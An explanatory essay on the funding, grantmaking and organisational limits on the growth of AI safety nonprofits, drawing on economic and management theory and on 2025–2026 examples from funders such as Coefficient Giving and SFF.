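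Adoption by AI companies or governments is better evidence, because the adopter has to spend time and money. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI systems, worked out a way for developers to base their safeguards on their models' measured capabilities. It reports that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. But a company may adopt a method because it is good for business. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies adopted it largely because it made chatbots more useful, and researchers still disagree about how much it reduces the most serious risks.

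Researchers judge each other's work inconsistently, even in fields with settled methods. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and each rejected more than half of those the other had accepted. If a nonprofit had based its decision to expand a team on whether one of its papers was accepted, that decision could have depended on which committee reviewed the paper.

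A renewed grant looks most like a repeat order, since a funder who could have spent the money elsewhere has decided to pay again. But Ruth McCambridge and Lester Salamon point out in Nonprofit Quarterly that the person who pays a nonprofit is often not the person who uses its service. In a 1991 study they describe, directors of programmes for homeless people in Boston discussed the programmes at far greater length with funders than with the people they served. Funders paid for basic food and shelter, and for housing anywhere that met the building code, sometimes hours from people's families. The homeless people wanted a community and help towards lasting employment. Renewed grants would have shown that the funders were satisfied, but little about whether homeless people were getting what they wanted.

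### Why donors pay for work they can't check

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation of why donors choose nonprofits over for-profit companies. Suppose a donor pays for meals in a distant country. The donor never sees the meals, so the owner of a for-profit relief company could deliver fewer and keep the difference. The nondistribution constraint forbids the people who control a nonprofit from keeping such a difference, which gives the donor a reason to prefer one. Hansmann called the problem contract failure, because the buyer cannot tell whether the seller has done what was agreed.

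Replying to a critic, Hansmann (1981) wrote that contract failure is much weaker in the services nonprofits typically sell than in those donors typically pay for. AI safety research is closer to meals that donors buy for people far away than to nursing home care. It may be an even harder case, because a funder can read the papers and still not know for years whether they helped.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, criticizes the theory. It argues that nonprofit managers have a reason to cut quality even though they cannot take home the profit, because lower quality saves effort as well as money. It also argues that the nonprofit form is a poor signal of trustworthiness, since an untrustworthy provider can adopt it at least as cheaply as a trustworthy one. Much of this reasoning is about consumers who pay a market price, but the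 point about effort also applies to donors.

Even if Hansmann is right, his theory does not help a funder choose between two nonprofits because, as *Agents Without Principals* notes, both are under the same constraint. The nonprofit form may help explain why AI safety groups can raise money at all, but it can't show which should double in size.

### Delegating by profit

Penrose argued that firms cope with size partly by decentralising, and profit figures make that much easier. In a company organised by function, one department makes all the products and another sells them. Neither has a profit of its own, so any dispute between them goes to head office, and every new product adds more disputes. From the 1920s, companies such as DuPont and General Motors reorganised into divisions, each of which made and sold its own line of products. Head office could then give each division a target return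 on investment (its profit divided by the money invested in it) and leave most decisions to the division's manager.

If a company's paint division earns $12 million on a $100 million investment and its dye division earns $3 million on the same amount, an executive who knows little about chemistry can see which manager to question. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, follows the economist Oliver Williamson in describing this arrangement as an imitation of a capital market inside the company. The divisions duplicate some of each other's staff, but Ouchi writes that the savings often make up for this.

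A research nonprofit can give each team a budget, but its accounts show only what the team costs. If one team spends $2 million on four papers and another spends the same on one, the director has to judge the papers to compare the teams. Suppose she has 24 weeks a year for oversight. If she could check a team from its accounts in one week, she could oversee 24 teams. If she has to read its papers, question its lead and consult outside experts, and this takes four weeks, she can oversee only six. A seventh team would require a second person who can judge research, and such people are usually research leads, whose time is already scarce.

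Counting papers would be a quicker way to judge research, but it would give teams a reason to split one result into three papers. Profit targets have a similar flaw, since a division's manager can raise this year's return by putting off investment. Corporate laboratories also produce work that has no price, so part of the difficulty comes from research itself rather than from nonprofit status. But a company with a bad laboratory will probably notice eventually, when its products sell less well.

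### Prices, rules or shared values

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi asked what organisations use when they can't rely on prices. He compared two departments of a company's parts business. In the purchasing department, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. For each item they asked three or four suppliers for a price, considered each supplier's reliability, and chose one. Competition kept the prices fair, so the buyers did not have to study how the suppliers worked.

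The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, including some 150 managers. Its foremen watched people work, checked each person's output at the end of the day and enforced written rules. The headcounts exaggerate the contrast with purchasing, because warehouse workers also had to fetch and pack the goods. Managers were a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff, at three out of 22. The managers' duties are better evidence for Ouchi's point, since a purchasing manager could mostly check whether an agent had bought at the lowest cost, while a foreman had to watch the work itself.

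Rules also fail when work is unusual or its results are ambiguous, because no standard fits. Ouchi's example is a hospital, where teamwork makes it almost impossible to measure what one doctor or nurse contributed. Hospitals rely on long training that teaches values as well as skills. Ouchi calls an organisation that depends on shared values a clan.

| Control by | Suits work where | Information used | What people must accept |
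|---|---|---|---|
| Market | results are easy to measure, even if goals conflict | prices | fair dealing |
| Rules | results are fairly hard to measure and goals partly conflict | rules | fair dealing and managers' authority |
| Shared values | results are very hard to measure but goals agree | traditions | fair dealing, managers' authority, common values and beliefs |

Most organisations mix all three. A research nonprofit has rules about expenses and holidays, but it cannot write a rule for recognising a good research idea. Under Ouchi's scheme it should rely on shared values, and many AI safety nonprofits do look for applicants who already care about the risks from AI.

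This kind of hiring takes up the time of research leads. In the earlier example, the leads had one lead-year free, enough for five newcomers at 0.2 each. Suppose it also takes 0.01 of a lead-year, or two to three working days, to assess each technically qualified candidate, and a share $s$ of them have the right values. The number of hires is then

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.01/s}$$

If half the candidates have the right values, the leads can hire between four and five people. If one in ten does, they can hire about three, and growth falls from 25% a year to about 17%. Growth also falls to 17% if teaching the values after hiring takes an extra 0.1 of a lead-year for each newcomer.

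Ouchi accepts this drawback because people who share an organisation's values need less supervision. If shared values cut the supervision of an established researcher from 0.1 to 0.08 of a lead-year, the 20 existing researchers use 1.6 lead-years instead of two, which leaves 1.4 for newcomers. Even if only one candidate in ten is suitable, the organisation can then grow by about 23%, close to the original 25%. But supervision falls only if the existing researchers already share the values, so a young organisation faces the drawback before it gets the benefit.

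Fast growth can also weaken the values themselves, because newcomers learn them from colleagues. If nobody leaves, an organisation that grows by 25% in a year will have one newcomer in every five staff, and one that doubles will have as many newcomers as established staff. This limits the rate of growth much as in Penrose's theory, except that newcomers are learning the organisation's values as well as how it works.

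Control by shared values has another weakness when there are no customers. People who share beliefs may also share a mistake, and their hiring process may turn away the applicant who would have noticed it. A firm with paying customers would at least see its sales fall if it made the same mistake.

### Why nonprofits seldom close

A firm whose customers leave usually has to close, and its staff and equipment can go to better uses. Nonprofits close much less often. In *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector*, Harrison and Laincz used tax returns from American public charities between 1989 and 2003. New charities appeared at a lower rate than for-profit service firms, but so few closed that their net rate of entry was nearly three times that of the firms. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2014), 12% of the nonprofits in their data disappeared within five years and 17% within ten. The same article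 cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 57% of companies started in 2005 were gone five years later. That period included a severe recession, so the gap would probably have been smaller in ordinary years.

Harrison and Laincz explain the pattern with an economic model in which organisations learn how efficient they are by operating. The owners of an inefficient firm close it when their money would earn more elsewhere. The managers of an inefficient nonprofit can't take its money elsewhere and may value the work itself, so they continue as long as they can fund it.

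These figures omitted some closures because small nonprofits did not have to file a return, so one that had stopped operating could stay listed for years. In 2011 and 2012 the US tax authority removed many such organisations under a new reporting rule. Harrison and Oxley (2025), in *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth*, counted the smallest filers and allowed for missed filings. They still found that only 1% to 2% of nonprofits closed each year, while 4% to 5% were new.

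Young nonprofits can do much worse than this average. Lecy and Van Holm (2015), in *The End is Nigh*, report that 5.3% of the nonprofits founded in 1992 had failed by 1995, while 24.3% of those founded in 2007 had failed by 2010. The later group went through the recession, and the new reporting rule may also have revealed closures that would have gone unnoticed in the 1990s.

Low exit rates might mean that donors pay too little attention, but they could also mean that donors chose well at the start. A commentator at Econlib, responding to Harrison and Laincz, wrote that the sector would probably be more effective if more nonprofits closed, because that would show that donors were moving their money to groups that work well. Exit rates also miss changes inside organisations that stay open. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, announced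 that it was winding down a research programme it had begun in 2017, because its leaders had lost hope in it.

No comparable figures exist for AI safety nonprofits. They may close more often than the average charity, since many depend on one large funder and could close if it stopped funding them. If weak groups do survive, they slow the growth of stronger ones by keeping research leads the stronger groups could have hired.

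### Selling some of the work

Epoch AI takes paid work alongside its grants. Its clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European Union's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch says it prefers clients who can teach it something or who make important decisions about AI. It also says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donations don't subsidise its clients. Each contract is therefore a market test, because the client could have hired somebody else. The contracts also bring in money that doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving.

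A client's payment shows only what the work is worth to that client. When an investment firm pays for research on trends in AI training, its payment shows that investors find the subject useful, but not that the research makes AI safer. Epoch tries to protect its independence by asking whether it can publish the work and keep full editorial control, with some exceptions for sensitive government projects.

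These protections matter because one contract went badly. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. The contract prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know OpenAI was involved. One of Epoch's leaders later said it had been a mistake not to be more open. Epoch now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data.

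METR chooses not to take money from the AI companies whose systems it assesses, because a company that paid for its own assessment could switch to a more lenient assessor. Credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers of the bonds they rate, were accused after the 2008 financial crisis of giving lenient ratings to keep their clients. METR's policy makes its findings easier to believe. But METR never learns how much a company would pay for an evaluation, and it has to raise from donors what it could have charged in fees.

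In a fundraising appeal, METR called growing its team of researchers and engineers the central constraint on its work. It added that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, because METR competes for staff with AI companies whose pay is rising fast. By this account, the supply of both excellent people and money limits METR.

METR is still not fully separate from the companies. It uses large amounts of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. The fundraising appeal also said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with some conditions, but its current policy rules out donations from employees of the leading ones. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office, a regulator. The contract is some evidence of demand for METR's work, and it does not make METR depend on the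 companies it assesses.

Other safety researchers have set up companies. Goodfire, which builds tools for examining what happens inside AI models, raised $50 million from investors in 2025. Elicit, an AI research assistant, began inside a nonprofit called Ought, which turned it into a separate company in 2023. A company can sell shares to pay for growth and give shares to its staff, which helps it compete with AI companies for researchers. It can also judge a product team by its sales.

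A company that raises money from investors gives them a claim on its profits, so it has less reason to do research that nobody will buy. Customers will pay for a tool that stops an AI system from embarrassing them or leaking their data, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Rising sales are therefore a better measure of progress on ordinary problems than on catastrophic ones. If the company sells to AI developers, it also depends for income on firms whose systems it may need to criticise, a conflict that METR avoids.

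## Can a shortage of grantmakers limit growth?

To expand, a grant-funded nonprofit has to persuade a funder. The funder relies on grantmakers, who investigate and select projects and sometimes help to create them. A grantmaker has to read the nonprofit's plan, question the people behind it and write a recommendation. If a funder has more money than its grantmakers have time to grant, a good nonprofit can run short of money while the funder still has some unspent.

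The AI safety field has few grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there are 30 to 60 worldwide, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker there. He distinguishes passive grantmaking, judging the proposals that arrive, from active grantmaking, working out what the field lacks and finding someone to build it.

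Active grantmaking takes far more hours per dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grantmaker has 1,500 hours a year for investigations. Renewing a $5 million grant takes 50 hours, or 10 hours per million dollars. Finding a founder and setting up a new organisation with $2 million takes 300 hours, or 150 hours per million. If a share $s$ of the money goes to new organisations, the grantmaker can move

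$$\frac{1500}{10\,(1-s) + 150\,s}$$

million dollars a year. That is $150 million if everything goes on renewals, $62.5 million if a tenth goes to new organisations, and about $39 million if a fifth does. How short a funder is of grantmakers therefore depends heavily on how much it wants to create.

### Coefficient Giving's account of its own limit

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) is the best-known statement of the shortage. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. He wrote in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main donors' foundation. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually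 "just sit in an account for another year". His team had already closed a call for grant applications to free staff for creating new organisations.

The post was a job advertisement, so Muehlhauser had a reason to stress the shortage. But he also explained why Coefficient Giving could not end it just by hiring more people. It sets a high bar for candidates, partly because managers' time is scarce, so it often hires fewer people than it planned. Some of his team's grantmakers came straight from university and were directing large sums within 18 months, but he can take on only so many such people before he needs more experienced managers to supervise them.

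This is close to Penrose's managerial limit, except that the organisation gives money away. Hazell adds that training is slow partly because a busy manager can't check a judgement about whether a founder will succeed as easily as they can check a researcher's paper before it goes out, so funders are slow to give new grantmakers full authority. A commenter suggested hiring more managers, and nobody from Coefficient Giving replied, but on Penrose's theory those managers would need training too.

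From old staff lists, Hazell estimated that Coefficient Giving's programme staff on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022 and grew another 2 to 2.5 times by 2025, or roughly 26% to 36% a year. Its funding commitments have grown much faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and as of September it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

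Unless Coefficient Giving's staff suddenly tripled, each of its grantmakers now moves far more money than before. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It also makes bigger grants, which need fewer hours per dollar. So staff time did not set a fixed limit on spending, and part of the limit came from the funder's own procedures. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. That may well be true when it creates organisations, where shorter forms save less time.

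Established organisations with a strong record seem to have had little trouble getting grantmakers' attention in 2026. Redwood Research received a recommendation for more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI for $68 million over three. Epoch lists $22.7 million for October 2026, a third of its total, so that entry is probably the first year's instalment. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, and needed only one grant investigation to get money for three years of growth. Coefficient Giving also says its grantmakers encouraged some grantees to bring bigger plans, so those grantees had planned for less than the funder was willing to pay for.

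### Why do good organisations still have funding gaps?

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, doubted this. Under Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why a funder with money available needs more staff when good recipients are easy to name. He pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which brings in part-time evaluators for a month or two and directs millions of dollars using common-sense judgements. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Alexander disclosed that he has sometimes been an SFF evaluator.

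SFF calls its method the S-Process, where the S stands for simulation. Each evaluator reads applications and enters a curve for each one, showing how valuable another dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. The evaluators meet, argue and adjust their curves. The funder enters similar curves for how much to defer to each evaluator, and software uses all the curves to propose grants, which the funder can change. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants for the funder Jaan Tallinn to make, compared with an earlier estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

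Zvi Mowshowitz, one of those evaluators, writes in his guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), that he spent far more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He had to rely on rules of thumb. He also found more good applications in 2025 than SFF could support, so SFF was short of money in the same period that Coefficient Giving was short of staff.

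Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rates highly can still have a funding gap:

- The organisation wants money from other funders, to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and that money is scarcer.
- It could use more money to good effect, but the extra work would achieve less per dollar than Coefficient Giving's other options.
- It became able to use more money only recently, soon after its last grant, and grantmakers can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
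- It is in the queue for a renewal or expansion that nobody has had time to investigate.

He added that Alexander might sometimes be out of date, because Coefficient Giving had approved a large grant that few people knew about yet. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the last year.

More grantmakers would help when a funding gap exists because an organization's needs changed recently or because it is still waiting in the queue. They would not directly help when the gap comes from a wish for other donors, and they would not make a low-value expansion worth funding. Muehlhauser's list shows how a shortage of grantmakers and visible funding gaps can exist together, but he didn't say how many gaps fall under each reason, so we can't tell how much the shortage contributes. Coefficient Giving could publish rough counts without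 naming anyone. One commenter similarly suggested that it tell SFF which reason applies to each applicant.

Alexander's argument also depends on the light process working at the scale he had in mind. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS. These grants total about $2.8 million, while he thought the four organisations could absorb $40 million, and much of the money for Palisade and METR was conditional on matching donations. A quick judgement may be good enough for a grant of half a million dollars but not for one of ten million. Muehlhauser also replied that new grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would mostly develop strategy and create organisations, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, only responds to applications.

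In 2026 Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round, which uses a lighter process than Coefficient Giving does. The round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, and Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of that, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a public grant platform.

That process takes little staff time but several months. Applications closed on 22 April and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. By contrast, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The company that runs SFF's 2026 round said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that the company had not passed on some grants that evaluators recommended. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations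 for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, so the process still involved some checking at the end.

### Are 28 safety workers per grantmaker few or many?

Marcus Abramovitch, who leads a small fund on Manifund's platform, tried to test whether grantmakers are in short supply by estimating their workload. He projected older estimates of the field's size forward to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and assumed about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He took the average organisation to have about ten staff, a figure he got by asking an AI model, so each grantmaker would handle about three grants. He thought a grantmaker could handle many more, especially since renewals for groups such as MATS and Redwood should need little review. Many of the 1,400 also need no grants because they work for AI companies or governments.

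A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio should count everyone who could be working on AI safety if funded, because grantmakers also bring people into the field. The grantmaker added that some renewals go through quickly, but others benefit from more time, for example to help a grantee make a key hire. Abramovitch answered that this larger group could include almost everyone alive. He accepted that bringing people in takes longer, but thought a lack of things to fund might mean that grantmakers should do research or start organisations themselves.

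If renewals are as quick as Abramovitch supposes, the ratio shows that AI safety has enough grantmakers to keep up with existing organisations, but it doesn't tell us whether more grantmakers would produce more good organisations. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, so the value of another grantmaker would depend on whether active grantmaking works. He had seen no evidence that justified confidence either way.

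The published evidence is thin. Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to describe, but he does cite the training programme MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019 when it was a side project for some students. It now trains about 100 people in each cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. That is a large return on a small grant, but the students had already started the project, so it is better evidence for funding early applicants than for recruiting founders. MATS is also only one success, and Hazell gives no failure rate.

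Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, may provide a better test. It calls for people to found AI safety organisations. Because founders come forward, it should use less staff time than searching for them one by one. Grantees can also apply for more funding as soon as their work goes well, so a fast-growing group need not wait for its first grant to end.

### Lowering the standard of scrutiny

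Some readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less, or hire people slightly below its bar, rather than leave money idle. By June 2026, Hazell thought AI safety funders were investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, though he called this a subjective impression. The changes Coefficient Giving announced in September also suggest a move toward less rigorous investigation.

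Readers also doubted that suitable people were so rare. Muehlhauser had extended the application deadline for lack of applicants, but according to a rejection email that one commenter posted, there were over 1,500 applications. Many applicants may have been unsuitable, and the email didn't include how many came close. By mid-October Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles, although it still took expressions of interest. If every missing grantmaker left $30 million idle, the organisation would have good reason to keep recruiting all year, unless it had no managers free to train new hires.

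Less scrutiny has drawbacks that the amount of money moved does not measure. Another commenter argued for care by citing Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI, which looked poor to him in hindsight. A bad grant can also keep research leads at a weak nonprofit, since weak nonprofits seldom close. The harm from delay depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. If that is a few years away, leaving $30 million idle for a year is a large loss, and a funder should accept more mistakes to avoid it.

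Venture investors face the same trade-off. In a survey of nearly 900 venture capitalists, Paul Gompers and colleagues (2020) found that a firm considers about 100 companies for each one it funds, rejects most of the others early, and spends about 118 hours investigating a typical deal. Investors rely on their networks and on referrals, so few deals come from founders who approach them cold. AI safety grantmakers ration their time similarly, and several of the larger funders rarely consider unsolicited proposals.

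However, an investor's decision matters less to a start-up's later growth. A start-up can seek its next round from many other firms, and its sales figures let a new investor judge it fairly quickly. One firm often leads the round and does most of the checking, while others invest on its terms. A safety nonprofit has fewer funders to approach and no sales figures to show them, so if its main funder is too busy, another would have to start investigating it almost from scratch.

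### New funders in 2026

More funders should ease this problem if they bring grantmakers as well as money. Manifund estimates what the larger funders give to AI safety and how many staff work on it:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | 2026 dollars per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
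| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | 11 | $9 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | $100 million | 12 | $8 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | 10 | $6 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | 2 | $23 million |

These figures are rough. The staff counts include people in operations, some money appears under two funders, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers more programmes than Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million. SFF and Lightcone Commons also rely on part-time evaluators who are not in the staff column.

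The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has much more money than staff to distribute it. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients or opened applications for AI safety grants. It was advertising 15 jobs, including one for a grantmaker for AI model safety. Groups that avoid money from AI companies, as METR does, may also not want grants from a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price.

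Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, adds more evaluators than new donors. It uses a version of SFF's process with fifteen part-time evaluators, including Alexander, and charges a 5% fee on top of each grant, part of which goes to the evaluators. Tallinn and Moskovitz are again among the donors. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has taken over small grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000, taking five days on average to reach a decision, and Coefficient Giving had transferred a programme for people changing careers to it. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin started in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years.

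The field also lost a source of early grants in August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. The fund had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, mostly to individuals and new projects. Its successor has one full-time employee.

These changes make it easier for a small new nonprofit to get a first grant, since several funders now decide within weeks. Moving from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million is harder, because most of the funders who can pay for that have more money than staff time. A shortage of grantmakers is therefore most likely to limit the growth of a research group that has outgrown BlueDot's grants but is not yet prominent enough for Coefficient Giving to seek out.

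## What does disagreement about research direction do to growth?

A nonprofit that has found a funder still has to decide what its new staff will work on. A paint company can grow by building a second plant and training people to run it like the first. A research organisation can grow by repeating its current work only if its leaders believe it is the right work, and in AI safety capable people disagree about that. This disagreement makes it harder to delegate work and to change course. But it also lets projects run with little contact between them, which removes some of the coordination that usually comes with size.

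### Is AI safety still preparadigmatic?

Kuhn used "paradigm" mainly to mean a scientific achievement so convincing that other researchers copy its methods and take their problems from it. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations and judge results by their own standards. So a mature field should have a model result that others build on, and agreement on which problems matter and what counts as a solution.

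Some people in AI safety dislike the label. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* doubted that those who use it share a precise meaning, and thought most of them had not read Kuhn. Critics also say that Kuhn's ideas rest on his own case studies. They add that he wrote about fields where researchers try to make discoveries, whereas AI safety researchers are trying to build a powerful AI system that is safe.

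Sociologists have tried to measure the agreement among researchers that Kuhn described. In the early 1970s, Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon asked members of 20 university departments to rank seven fields by how much researchers in each field agreed on theory and methods. The departments gave largely similar rankings. *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (Pfeffer, 1993) reviews this work and later measures that don't need a survey, such as dissertation length and the longest chain of courses in which each is required for the next. Researchers who agree need fewer pages to explain themselves and can teach in longer sequences. A scale built from such measures had a correlation above 0.8 with the survey, but the comparison covered only those seven fields.

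Nobody seems to have measured AI safety in this way, and its branches differ so much that a single conclusion about all of them would be misleading.

Capability evaluation, which tests what AI systems can do, comes closest to having a paradigm. Evaluators set a task, run the system and score the result, a method they took from machine learning, where researchers have long compared systems on shared tests. But evaluators still disagree about what a score implies. For example, a system that fails a test of hacking skill might succeed with better tools or more attempts. The sociologist Richard Whitley, whom Pfeffer quotes, noticed that in other sciences too, the importance of results "may remain vague and subject to disputes" even when techniques are standard.

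Interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, has results that other researchers copy but no agreed standard of success. Many build on the "Circuits" articles of 2020, in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced how small groups of artificial neurons detect features of an image. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field with data up to June 2026, counts about 34 papers on interpretability in 2020 and 657 in 2025. But in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to methods it could test on practical problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued soon afterwards that complete understanding was still the right goal. More papers will not settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of the work.

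Theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, fits the label "pre-paradigmatic" best. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of idealised agents, describes the field as having no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, although researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems they want to explain. Much of Dovetail's own work is a search for definitions.

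AI safety's move from philosophy to experiments may suggest that the field has matured, but it doesn't show that researchers agree on direction. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The first figure is unreliable because it is based on only nine events, and the later counts partly reflect how thoroughly the history covers recent years. In a 2026 online debate about recruiting people into AI safety, one participant called most current alignment work useless, though he thought this was true of most work in any field.

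When researchers in one part of AI safety settle on shared methods, that part may stop counting as AI safety. According to the same history, the number of papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that companies adopted for chatbots, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the method became ordinary machine learning. The work still called AI safety could therefore look preparadigmatic for a long time, even if researchers keep solving some of the field's problems.

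### Uncertain tasks and separate projects

Whitley compared sciences by their task uncertainty and mutual dependence. Task uncertainty is high when researchers can't predict what their work will produce or disagree about how much a result matters. Mutual dependence is high when they need one another's results, techniques or approval. Many AI safety projects combine high task uncertainty with fairly low mutual dependence, which have opposite effects on growth.

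Uncertainty makes delegation take more of a research lead's time, because the lead can't describe the correct answer when handing over a project and has to keep checking whether the work is still worth doing. In the earlier example, each established researcher needs 0.1 lead-year of supervision a year, and the organisation can grow by 25%. If uncertainty raises the figure to 0.12, growth falls to 15%. At 0.15, supervising the existing staff takes all the leads' time and the organisation can't hire anyone.

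University research shows a similar pattern. Lodahl and Gordon found that scientists in fields with more agreement wanted and used more graduate assistants. Pfeffer and a co-author later found that the level of agreement was the most important factor in whether researchers worked alone, with one or two others, or in a larger group. These studies compare whole disciplines, so some of the difference may come from equipment. A physics experiment often needs a team whether or not its members agree. But agreement is still a plausible explanation. Whitley wrote that the more predictable the outcomes of tasks are, the more an organisation can plan the tasks in advance, divide them finely and coordinate them through a hierarchy.

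Disagreement also makes it harder to keep leaders and to pay people unequally. Pfeffer reports that department heads changed more often in fields with less agreement, and that the same pay gap caused more dissatisfaction there. A safety nonprofit that pays a few researchers much more to keep them from joining an AI company may cause more resentment than a chemistry laboratory that did the same, because its other staff may not agree that those few do the best work.

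Low dependence helps, because separate projects avoid most of the communication between pairs of people that, by Brooks's law, overloads a growing team. Suppose an organisation divides into teams of six, each with one lead, and only the leads talk across teams:

| People | Pairs in one project | Pairs in teams of six, plus pairs of leads |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 276 | 66 |
| 48 | 1,128 | 148 |
| 96 | 4,560 | 360 |

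In the single project, the number of pairs per person rises from 11.5 at 24 people to 47.5 at 96. With separate teams, it rises only from 2.75 to 3.75. An organisation with many independent projects should therefore be able to grow much larger before reaching this kind of overload than a software company whose staff all work on one product.

The projects are never fully separate, because they share computers, an office, a reputation and usually a main funder. In Whitley's theory, concentrated funding itself makes researchers more dependent on one another, because they all have to persuade the same people that their work matters. An organisation whose teams pursue rival agendas still has to explain all of them to Coefficient Giving.

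### When does researchers' freedom beat central direction?

If people disagree about which project is best, an organisation can let its leaders choose or let each researcher choose. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) model when each is better by comparing universities, where scientists choose, with companies, where managers do.

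In the model, a line of research has several stages and pays off only if all of them succeed. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which completes the stage with probability $p$, or an alternative that appeals for other reasons but doesn't advance the line. The chance that the scientist prefers the practical approach is $\alpha$. A free scientist accepts a salary of $R$. One whom a manager can direct wants an extra $(1-\alpha)z$, where $z$ is the cost to the scientist of doing the less attractive work. If completing the stage is worth $\Pi$, the expected gains are

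$$\text{directed: } p\Pi - R - (1-\alpha)z \qquad\qquad \text{free: } \alpha p\Pi - R$$

Directing scientists is better when $p\Pi$ is greater than $z$. Early in a line of research $\Pi$ is small, because so many later stages could still fail. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten stages. If a success at the first stage leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the rest, that success is worth about $10 million. Low-paid scientists who choose their own work may then be the better choice. Near the end, salaries are small relative to the value of success, so it is better to keep everyone on the task.

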